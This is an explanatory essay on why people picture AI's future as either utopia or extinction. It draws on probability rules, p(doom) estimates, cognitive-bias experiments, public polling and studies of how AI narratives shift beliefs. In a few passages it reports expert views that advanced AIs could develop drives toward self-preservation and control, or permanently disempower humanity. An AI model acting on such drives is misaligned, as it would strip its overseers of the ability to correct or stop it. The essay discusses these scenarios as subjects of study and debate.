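# Why people expect AI to end in utopia or disaster, and what forecasting research says about scenarios and stories

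## What a polarised view of AI's future is, and how it differs from a wide one

Predictions about where artificial intelligence (AI) will lead often come in two versions. In the hopeful one, machines that outperform people at almost everything cure diseases, do most of the work and make everybody rich. In the grim one, the same machines kill humanity or permanently take control from it. Psychologists have run experiments on why people reduce a range of possibilities to its two extremes, and forecasting researchers have measured how the wording of a question changes the probabilities people give. AI researchers disagree about whether the two extremes are the most likely outcomes.

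Both endings have sincere defenders. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with anything like today's techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say they don't mean this as hyperbole. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told reporters outside the White House on 29 September 2026 that the most likely result of AI and humanoid robots is an "age of abundance" in which people receive a high income whether or not they work. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, quotes Musk's prediction that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present had, including himself.

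Musk has also put the risk of human extinction from AI as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Debates, camps and individuals

"Polarised" can describe a public debate that mentions only utopia and disaster, two camps that disagree, or one person who puts most of their probability on the two extremes. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others.

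Commentators often complain that public debate about AI is polarised. The Week's *Future of generative AI* quotes the news site Vox as saying that talk about AI "usually goes one of two ways", towards the end of civilisation or a shortcut to utopia. The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World*, a newsletter essay, quotes the blogger Freddie deBoer on a podcast episode whose title gave two possibilities for AI, the end of the world or the dawn of a new one. DeBoer objected that the safest bet, a world that mostly goes on as before, "has been written out of the conversation". The essay compares superintelligence to a magic button with a tiny chance of solving every problem and a tiny chance of killing everyone. That leaves nearly all the probability for outcomes in between, but only because both chances are assumed to be tiny. Someone who thinks each is 40% has just 20% left for everything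 else.

The complaint fits podcasts and opinion pages better than newspapers. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 news articles about AI. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About half were stories of caution (risk, regulation, harm) or innovation (progress, efficiency, growth), and the rest fell into neither group. Even among cautionary stories, one about regulation is much less extreme than one about extinction. The two models agreed only modestly on which moral keywords were most common, so the proportions are rough.

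Even if a debate mentioned only utopia and disaster, readers could infer little from that about what its participants expect. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may talk about nothing else because it would matter so much.

There is better evidence that experts fall into camps. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out what lies behind gaps like this. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. An opposing cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Only about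 a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, so the size of each camp is uncertain. The survey also didn't ask whether the "tool" camp, which thinks catastrophe unlikely, expects paradise or a more ordinary change like the spread of the spreadsheet.

A person has a polarised distribution when they put most of the probability on very good and very bad outcomes, with little in the middle. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", which leaves nothing for a middling result. The exact zero probably deserves little weight, because he was answering a question on stage about a term he said he hates. But his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is consistent with this view. In it, he wrote that most people underestimate both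 how radical the upside could be and how bad the risks could be.

### Five outcomes, and an average that nobody believes

A distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Suppose we sort AI's possible futures into five outcomes, from very good to very bad. Four of them have names from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which The Algorithmic Bridge borrows. The best is "Singularia", an AI-driven heaven. Next is "Futurama", a recognisable world in which AI remains a tool and has good social consequences. The third is a middling outcome. The fourth is "AI-Dystopia", a recognisable world in which AI is still a tool but has bad social consequences. The worst is "Paperclipalypse", an AI-driven hell.

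The borders between these categories are fuzzy. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people still love their families and swim in lakes. Readers could reasonably call that future "good" or "very good".

Here are some invented views:

| | Very good | Good | Middling | Bad | Very bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
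| Wide view | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Polarised view | 45% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 45% |
| Confident optimist | 88% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Confident pessimist | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% | 88% |
| Average of optimist and pessimist | 45% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 45% |

Someone with a wide view of AI's future doesn't know how things will turn out and takes every outcome seriously. A polarised view is narrower, because the person who holds it is nearly sure that AI will end in either utopia or disaster, but doesn't know which. A confident optimist has little doubt that things will go well. Messer (2026) comes close to this position in *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, writing that the death of humanity is not coming but "the most magical age in human history" is.

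The last row, which averages the optimist's and the pessimist's forecasts, is identical to the polarised row, but neither person holds a polarised view. Each gives the ending the other expects a 2% chance. The two experts are confident and disagree with each other, but a reader who saw only the average would think each was torn between expecting utopia and expecting disaster.

To see the difference, we can score the outcomes from +2 for very good to −2 for very bad (equal steps are arbitrary, but they keep the numbers simple) and measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The polarised view and the average row both have a variance of 3.68. All of the polarised view's variance is one person's uncertainty, whereas the optimist and the pessimist behind the average row each have a variance of only 0.58, and the remaining 3.10 comes from the distance between them.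 *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) proves that this kind of split, into average individual uncertainty plus disagreement, holds for a large family of uncertainty measures. Computing it requires the individual answers.

A statistician can average quantiles instead of the probabilities of each outcome, but the result is still a view that neither person holds. This method averages the scores that the two people place at the 10th percentile, then does the same for every other percentile. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows the difference using two bell curves: averaging their probabilities produces two humps, while averaging their quantiles produces one. For our optimist and pessimist, averaging quantiles gives the middling outcome a 76% probability, although each of them gives it only 2%. *bayprior* (2026),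 a paper on software for collecting expert judgements, recommends reporting disagreement separately when experts' beliefs barely overlap, because pooling may obscure it.

### What the probability rules require

The five outcomes in the table are exclusive, since no two can happen together, and exhaustive, since one of them must happen. Such a division of the outcome space (everything the question allows for) is called a partition, and its probabilities must sum to 100%. If someone raises their probability of disaster by ten percentage points, they must lower their probabilities for the other outcomes by ten points in total.

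A list of scenarios usually doesn't cover every possible outcome. A scenario describes one way the future could go, typically as a connected story, and two vivid scenarios may together cover only a small share of the possibilities. To be exhaustive, the list needs an "everything else" category, and omitting that category does not make its probability zero.

The other rule is that "A and B" can never be likelier than A alone or B alone, because every future that contains both also contains each. *Elon Musk* (Hilotin, 2026), a news report on Musk's remarks, lists what his prediction requires, including cheap and reliable humanoid robots and plentiful energy and computing capacity. If the robots have a 60% chance and the energy and computing capacity together have a 70% chance, the chance of getting all of them is at most 60%. It is 42% (60% × 70%) if the two are independent, and could be as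 low as 30% if they tend to exclude each other. A further requirement can lower the chance or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. But abundance might also arrive without humanoid robots, so it can be likelier than any one story about how it happens.

Conditional claims need similar care. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what would happen if someone built superintelligence with methods like today's. A reader who is 95% confident in that claim, but sees only a 50% chance that anyone will build it that way this century, should put the chance that someone does and disaster follows at 47.5%. Any other route to the same disaster would add to the total probability.

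These rules only catch contradictions, and every row in the table satisfies them. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that treating probability as a degree of belief requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not to match reality.

### Medians, means and "p(doom)"

The median of a distribution is the point with half the probability on each side, and the mean is the average of the outcomes weighted by probability. Both are "middling" for the wide view in the table and for the polarised view, even though the person with the polarised view gives that outcome a 2% chance. Anyone who knew only the median or the mean would think the people holding these two views agreed.

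Surveys use the same words to summarise answers across people, which causes confusion. If five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%. Both figures are correct, but the median is the middle expert's answer, while the mean is pulled upward by the single answer of 82%.

Medians across people also may not add up to 100%. For the wide view, the optimist and the pessimist in the table, the median answers for the five outcomes are 15%, 6%, 2%, 6% and 15%, which total 44%. Means always total 100%, so surveys that ask for the probabilities of several outcomes tend to report means, which can produce the two-ended average described above.

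The most widely quoted single number is "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It doesn't show how the person spreads the remaining probability across other outcomes. If doom means the very bad outcome, the holder of the wide view has a p(doom) of 15%, but so does someone who puts the other 85% entirely on "very good" or entirely on "middling". Readers can judge whether Amodei's view is polarised only because he gave the 75% as well as the 25%.

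"Doom" has no fixed meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that it generally includes extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, but that the exact list varies. Some estimates are more specific. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Other estimates differ between sources. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, while Axios has him at 10% to 20% for extinction. A change of mind, a different definition of doom or a decision to defer to colleagues could each explain a gap that size.

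A single probability also leaves out how firmly someone holds it. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. For example, you might know that one coin is fair, while another has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely as far as you can tell. You would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both. If each coin then landed heads three times in a row, you would keep the fair coin at 50% but should raise the other to 80%. Two people with the same p(doom) can likewise respond very differently to the same news.

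### When an extreme expectation is a bias

A polarised distribution can be reasonable, because some processes rarely produce middling outcomes. A rocket launch, for example, mostly either reaches orbit or loses the payload. An engineer who gives those results probabilities of 90% and 9%, with 1% for a partial success, has a polarised distribution and may well have good judgement. Spreading the probability evenly across the three outcomes would be a mistake. Some people argue that middling outcomes are also unlikely for AI, and that claim has to be judged by arguments about AI.

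It makes sense to call an expectation biased when it departs from what the evidence supports or changes with wording that shouldn't matter, but not just because it is extreme.

Views of AI's future are hard to check against evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that estimates of existential risk from AI rest on theoretical arguments and expert judgement about things that have never occurred, and that there is no standard method for producing these estimates. DeBoer's remark that continuity is always the best bet appeals to the track record of past technologies. That record is real evidence, but its weight depends on whether AI resembles those technologies.

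Comparing news about AI with news about other subjects can sometimes separate a reaction to AI from a general habit. Piper and Pearman found that North American news articles about AI carried a cautionary moral more often than those from the other regions in their study, by 15.1 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5.0 points once they accounted for how negative each article was. Their statistical model also estimated that North American articles had a 41% chance of a negative tone when they were about other subjects, compared with 33% when they were about AI. So a good part of the extra caution goes along with a regional habit of negative reporting, though this is a correlation and doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

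Experiments rely heavily on the wording check because it requires no knowledge of the future. A researcher might ask one group for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and a comparable group for the chance that it does not. The two answers should add up to 100%. If the first group averages 5% and the second averages 80%, the phrasing has moved the implied risk from 5% to 20%. The check works only if the change in wording is irrelevant. Asking about "the next ten years" instead of "ever" changes the question, so the answer should differ too. A mismatch shows that at least one group's average is wrong, but not which one, and the risk that the evidence supports could be higher than both.

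## Experiments on why people reduce a range to its two ends

The psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil ran six studies, with 1,851 participants, on how people summarise mixed evidence. In *The Binary Bias* (2018), they report that people sort graded evidence into two bins, such as "for" and "against", and then compare the bins, giving too little weight to how strong each piece of evidence is. Fisher and Keil call this the binary bias.

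One of the six studies had 605 online participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*. Each participant read 17 claims that differed in direction and strength. Some participants read scientists' findings about a new medication, which one group had found made hunger "2 times more likely" and another "4 times less likely". Others read eyewitness testimony, social judgements or consumer reviews. Everyone then picked the rating that best matched their overall impression.

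Fisher and Keil expected these ratings to follow an "imbalance score", the number of positive claims minus the number of negative claims, regardless of their strength. Suppose nine groups of scientists find that the medication doubles the chance of hunger, and eight find that it cuts the chance to a quarter. The imbalance score is +1, so someone who only counts claims will think the medication makes hunger slightly more likely. But the decreases are larger, so if we average the 17 results in a way that makes a doubling and a halving cancel out, the medication makes hunger about 25% less likely.

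Participants' ratings rose and fell with the imbalance score, but they also depended on which claim came first, so people weren't only counting. Fisher and Keil found the same bias when they presented data as bar charts, pie charts, dot plots and verbal descriptions, and when participants judged menu prices or factories' carbon dioxide emissions. They suspect the bias is a shortcut for getting through a lot of information quickly.

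Ocean (2023), in *Weighting ratings*, found partial support for this by asking people to judge ten products or services from their star ratings. People treated three, four and five stars as broadly similar positive signals, and one star as a very negative one. That resembles two bins, but the break was at two stars rather than in the middle of the scale. The average rating also still influenced people's judgements the most, which wouldn't be true if they were only counting good and bad reviews.

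The binary bias would explain why people expect AI's future to be either good or bad better than it would explain why they expect either utopia or disaster. Someone with this bias groups "AI will make hospitals a bit more efficient" with "AI will cure every disease".

### Treating the likelier explanation as certain

People also simplify when they use one uncertain belief to predict something else. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) describes eight studies in which participants learned about two hypotheses that both fitted the available information, though one was more plausible. It reports that participants agreed the less plausible hypothesis might be true but ignored it when they made predictions. The name comes from computing, because people treated a belief like a bit, which is either 1 or 0.

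Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% if advanced AIs remain tools and 40% if they develop drives of their own. Anna thinks there is a 70% chance that they remain tools and a 30% chance that they develop drives. If she weighs both possibilities, her estimate of the risk is 13.4% (70% × 2% + 30% × 40%). If she drops the less likely one, it is 2%. Ben puts 70% on drives and 30% on tools.

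| | Anna's chance of catastrophe | Ben's chance of catastrophe | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighing both possibilities | 13.4% | 28.6% | 15.2 points |
| Dropping the less likely one | 2% | 40% | 38 points |

Digitizing makes Anna more relaxed and Ben more worried than their own estimates justify, and it more than doubles the gap between them. So it could help create opposing camps like those Field found among AI experts, although Field didn't test for this. It doesn't explain well why one person would split most of their probability between the two extremes, because someone who treats the likelier possibility as certain will sound like a confident optimist or pessimist.

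Giving people explicit probabilities sometimes keeps them from ignoring the less likely possibility, but not always. In earlier experiments, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, found that participants could weigh both possibilities when they had all the probabilities they needed. But Johnson and Hill, in *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, found that people predicting asset prices ignored the less likely possibility even when its stated probability was as high as 30%. Experience with investing made no difference.

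### Memory for the best and worst results

A person could sort the future into "slightly better" and "slightly worse" and treat one as certain without ever thinking about utopia or extinction. Research on memory offers a reason why extremes in particular come to mind.

Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch ran four experiments on choices people make from experience. In *Extreme Outcomes Sway Risky Decisions from Experience* (2014), they conclude that people give too much weight to the highest and lowest outcomes in any given setting. In a companion paper, *Remembering the best and worst of times* (Madan, Ludvig and Spetch, 2013), they tested whether memory was responsible.

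In the companion paper's first experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two doors on a screen. On some trials, one door gave a sure gain of 20 points and the other gave an even chance of 40 points or nothing. On other trials, the same amounts were losses. After 288 trials, participants said which result of each door came to mind first and estimated how often each result had occurred. The best and worst results (+40 and −40) came to mind first more often than the zeros. Participants also overestimated how often these extremes had occurred relative to the zeros, although each risky door produced its two results equally often.

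The second experiment added 40 points to every result, so nobody could lose points. Zero, previously an unremarkable result, was now the worst one available. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu report in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018) that people took the risky door 55% of the time when it could produce the best result in the game, but only 14% of the time when it could produce the worst. The amounts at stake were the same size in both cases.

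The effect also lasts for at least several days. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* reports a preregistered experiment with 277 people that tested delays of up to a week between learning and choosing.

Psychologists are less sure what makes an outcome extreme. Perhaps only the very best and very worst outcomes have extra influence on people's choices, or perhaps an outcome's influence grows steadily with its distance from the middle. *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?* describes two experiments designed to separate these explanations, but neither explanation fully accounted for people's choices. Under the first explanation, people thinking about AI would give extra weight only to utopia and extinction, while under the second they would also give some extra weight to a merely unpleasant future.

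Rarity has the opposite effect, since people who learn from experience tend to act as if rare events were even rarer than they are. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an event is both rare and extreme. They recruited 250 students and analysed data from 241. One group could take a sure 4 points or a 10% chance of 40 points, the best result in their version of the game. The two options were worth the same on average, but students took the gamble only 24% of the time. In another group, the rare good result was losing nothing instead of 40 points, which wasn't an extreme in that version, and students took the gamble 7% of the time. Being extreme made a rare result count for more, but rarity had the larger effect.

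### A mind that can imagine only a few outcomes

Lieder and colleagues argue that overrepresenting extremes can be a sensible use of limited time. If you were deciding whether to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, you might picture a few games, with each outcome coming to mind as often as it would really happen. You would picture surviving five times out of six, so you could easily picture several games without dying in any of them. Lieder and colleagues calculate that you'd need to imagine 51 games to be at least 99.99% sure of refusing to play. For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, you'd need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of considering it at all.

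They propose that people imagine outcomes according to a different rule, which they call utility-weighted sampling:

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

Here q(o) is the chance that outcome o comes to mind, p(o) is its real probability and u(o) is how good or bad it is. The reference value ū is what you would normally expect, such as the average result of similar past decisions. The bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, and "∝" means "is proportional to". An outcome comes to mind more often if it is more likely or further from normal in either direction. In Russian roulette, where death is vastly worse than surviving is good, you would almost always think of death first.

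We can apply the rule to the earlier wide view of AI's future, with the same scores from +2 to −2 and the middle score, 0, as the reference value.

| | Very good | Good | Middling | Bad | Very bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| How often it comes to mind | 30% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 30% |

The two extremes come to mind twice as often as their probabilities warrant. The middling outcome, which is the most likely, never comes to mind because the reference value equals it exactly. With a slightly different reference value, it would come to mind occasionally.

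People can imagine an outcome often without overestimating its probability. In the model, they partly correct for their skewed imagination by giving each imagined outcome less weight the further it is from normal, but this correction needs many imagined outcomes to work well. Suppose a dramatic outcome and a mild one are equally likely, but the dramatic one is four times as far from normal and so comes to mind 80% of the time. If you imagine just one outcome, you have nothing to weigh it against, so your estimate of the dramatic outcome's probability will average 80%. If you imagine two, it will average about 70%, and it approaches the correct 50% only as you imagine many more. This suggests that people who have thought about AI's future for years should be less prone to the bias than people who have just heard the question, although none of these studies tested that.

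Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and to rate how extreme each event was. The researchers excluded 22 people for failing attention checks. The remaining participants overestimated suicide by 927% and divorce by 27%, and slightly underestimated headaches. Across 37 events, participants tended to overestimate the more extreme ones by more, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would be a perfect match in ranking). But the extreme events were usually rarer too, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons, including news coverage. The experiments with doors are better evidence on the effect of extremity because the extreme and ordinary results were equally common.

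The model also correctly predicted the direction of the memory effects in those experiments, but often overestimated their strength. In a separate test on 60 choices between gambles with stated odds, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with people's choices, compared with 0.92 for the best competing models.

If Lieder and colleagues are right, someone deciding what to do about AI may be wise to think a lot about extinction, even if it is unlikely. But that person would be wrong to judge how likely extinction is by how much they think about it.

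### From doors and ratings to AI

None of these studies covered AI's future, so applying them to it is an inference. I expect the binary bias to carry over fairly easily, since it appeared with many kinds of material and conflicting AI forecasts are much like conflicting scientific reports.

The memory results are harder to apply to AI, because participants had seen the doors' results hundreds of times, whereas people know AI's possible outcomes only from descriptions, including those in news and fiction. Mason and colleagues note that people usually give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about a gamble, and too little when they learn about it from experience. Reading about AI might therefore lead people to give extreme outcomes too much weight, but the gambles in such experiments come with exact odds, which AI's future does not.

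A more direct test would give two groups the same number of hopeful and worried AI forecasts, but make the worried ones mild for one group and catastrophic for the other. If both groups formed much the same impression, that would show the binary bias affecting how people read AI forecasts. Asking them a week later which forecasts they remembered would test whether extreme forecasts are more memorable.

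### When 50% means "I don't know"

People sometimes answer 50% because they think the odds are even, as with a fair coin, and sometimes because they have no idea. This habit of answering can make someone look polarised when they aren't.

Suppose a survey has one question about the chance that AI leads to utopia and another about the chance that it leads to disaster. Someone with no idea might answer 50% to both. Because the answers add up to 100%, they look like a belief that AI will lead to one extreme or the other. A third question, about the chance of a middling outcome, would help to show whether the person believes that. Someone who really expects one of the two extremes should answer 0%, while someone who uses 50% to mean "I don't know" may well answer 50% again, for an impossible total of 150%.

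People who answer 50% because they have no idea can also pull up a survey's mean. If 70 people put the chance of disaster at 5% and another 30 say 50% for this reason, the mean is 18.5%. Researchers can reduce the problem by offering a "don't know" option, or by asking people who answer 50% what they meant.

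## What stories about AI do to public fears and hopes

Most people know AI's possible futures only from stories in films, in the news or on stage. Two Cambridge researchers surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, they argue that control separates each hope from its fear. For example, people hope that intelligent weapons will give an army power over others, and fear that the weapons will turn on it.

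*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of the British public on these eight ideas. It was published years before ChatGPT, so its figures are dated. The 1,078 respondents came from an online market research panel, weighted to match the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI saw all eight ideas in random order, without labels marking them as hopes or fears. They rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the paper counts scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

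| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immortality (hope) | Let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Make our bodies more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | Take over everyday tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
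| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | Make us prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | Become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Ease and immortality excited more people than they worried, but the other two hopes, a perfect friend and a stronger military, did the opposite. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the drawback despite the cheerful description, since a perfect artificial friend might replace human ones. If so, one person can have both a hope and the matching fear about the same development.

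Most respondents didn't feel strongly about every idea. At least 41% fell into neither group on each one, and 58% did on ease. Cave and colleagues still thought it notable that 10% to 20% of people expected outcomes as extreme as living forever.

In 2018 and 2019, Hautala and Heino interviewed 35 AI and robotics practitioners about the best, worst and likeliest futures they could imagine (*Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, 2023). On average, the practitioners placed the likely future near the best one on whether humans and AI will coexist, between the best and worst on inequality and dependence on technology, and near the worst on the concentration of corporate power. Asking only about the best and worst futures would not have shown these differences.

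### Polling in 2026

Public opinion has become more negative since then. In a June 2026 survey of 3,510 adults by the Office for National Statistics, Britain's official statistics agency, 38% thought AI brings more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024, while 13% thought it brings more benefits (ONS, 2026). In April, *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from The Policy Institute at King's College London, found that 41% of the UK public were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

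The most common answer to the ONS question, chosen by 43%, was that the benefits and risks are equal. Some of those people presumably expect a bit of each, but someone who gives utopia and disaster a 45% chance each could choose the same answer, so we can't count all 43% as moderates.

American polls find more people negative than positive about AI, but the answer options make a large difference to the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) asked people to choose between more harm and more good in their daily lives, and 53% chose harm while 34% chose good. The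 two questions differ in other ways too, but many people who would choose a middle option seem to lean positive when they have to pick a side.

The best evidence on how many people choose the extremes is an October 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which Roser also covers. In that survey, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% called it "extremely good", and about four in five chose neither.

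Yet 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results are compatible, because people can be very concerned about something they think unlikely. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Worry about extinction has also begun to follow political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the advances alone don't explain the difference. Perhaps the two groups hear different stories about AI, or trust different people to tell them.

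### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Experiments can show how a story affects the people who hear it, which polls can't do because people choose what to read. The experiment most directly relevant to AI tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

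For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and ideology, but these weren't random samples of either country.

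Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

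The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
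| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of existential harm. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, although only one rise was significant. The other fell by 0.42 in the second study, just missing significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce that fall.

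That is good evidence against a large distraction effect of this kind, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The capability question is also ambiguous. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and someone can think AI could cause extinction without thinking it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the headlines most clearly affected answers to the original question.

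Participants in the study considered existential harm less likely than either immediate harms or benefits. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a few frightening headlines can make ordinary readers expect AI to end the world.

Critics who call extinction talk a distraction are often worried about institutions' attention rather than individuals' opinions. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but a parliament that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes is fairly cautious in summarizing the work in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.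 We also can't learn much from five headlines about the effect of reading such news every week for years.

### A talk at Harvard

A live talk gives a speaker more time to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky to about 180 people at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. Audience members asked questions afterward.

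*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers of 89 people before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the ranges are wide and the average change was smaller than 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

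People who knew less beforehand moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert row is based on two people, so it shows very little. The rest of the pattern would fit either of two explanations. Soares may have had good arguments that the better-informed had already taken into account, or weak arguments that the newcomers didn't yet know the replies to.

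The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who attend a weekday evening talk on why AI might kill everyone probably already take the idea seriously.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the shifts are 3,734 times more probable if people tended to move upwards than if up and down were equally likely. That only rules out chance, and without a control group we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from, say, feeling that a higher answer was expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possible social pressure, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the average shift would look too large. The organisers asked about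 familiarity only afterwards, so people who had just changed their minds may have underestimated how much they had known beforehand.

Nor do the answers show whether anyone's view became polarised, because the survey asked only about disaster.

### How a story could change a belief

The best-known psychological explanation of how stories can make an event seem likelier is availability. People judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. A film about a robot uprising provides a memorable example, but few films show AI making modest improvements to insurance claims. If extremes are also easier to remember, as the experiments with doors suggest, the effect should be stronger for utopia and extinction. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that superintelligence is easy to discuss because writers can tell vivid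 stories about it, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

The British survey fits this explanation. The four ideas that most people had heard of were also the four that most people thought likely. But people may talk more about ideas that are already plausible, and eight ideas are too few to show which explanation is right.

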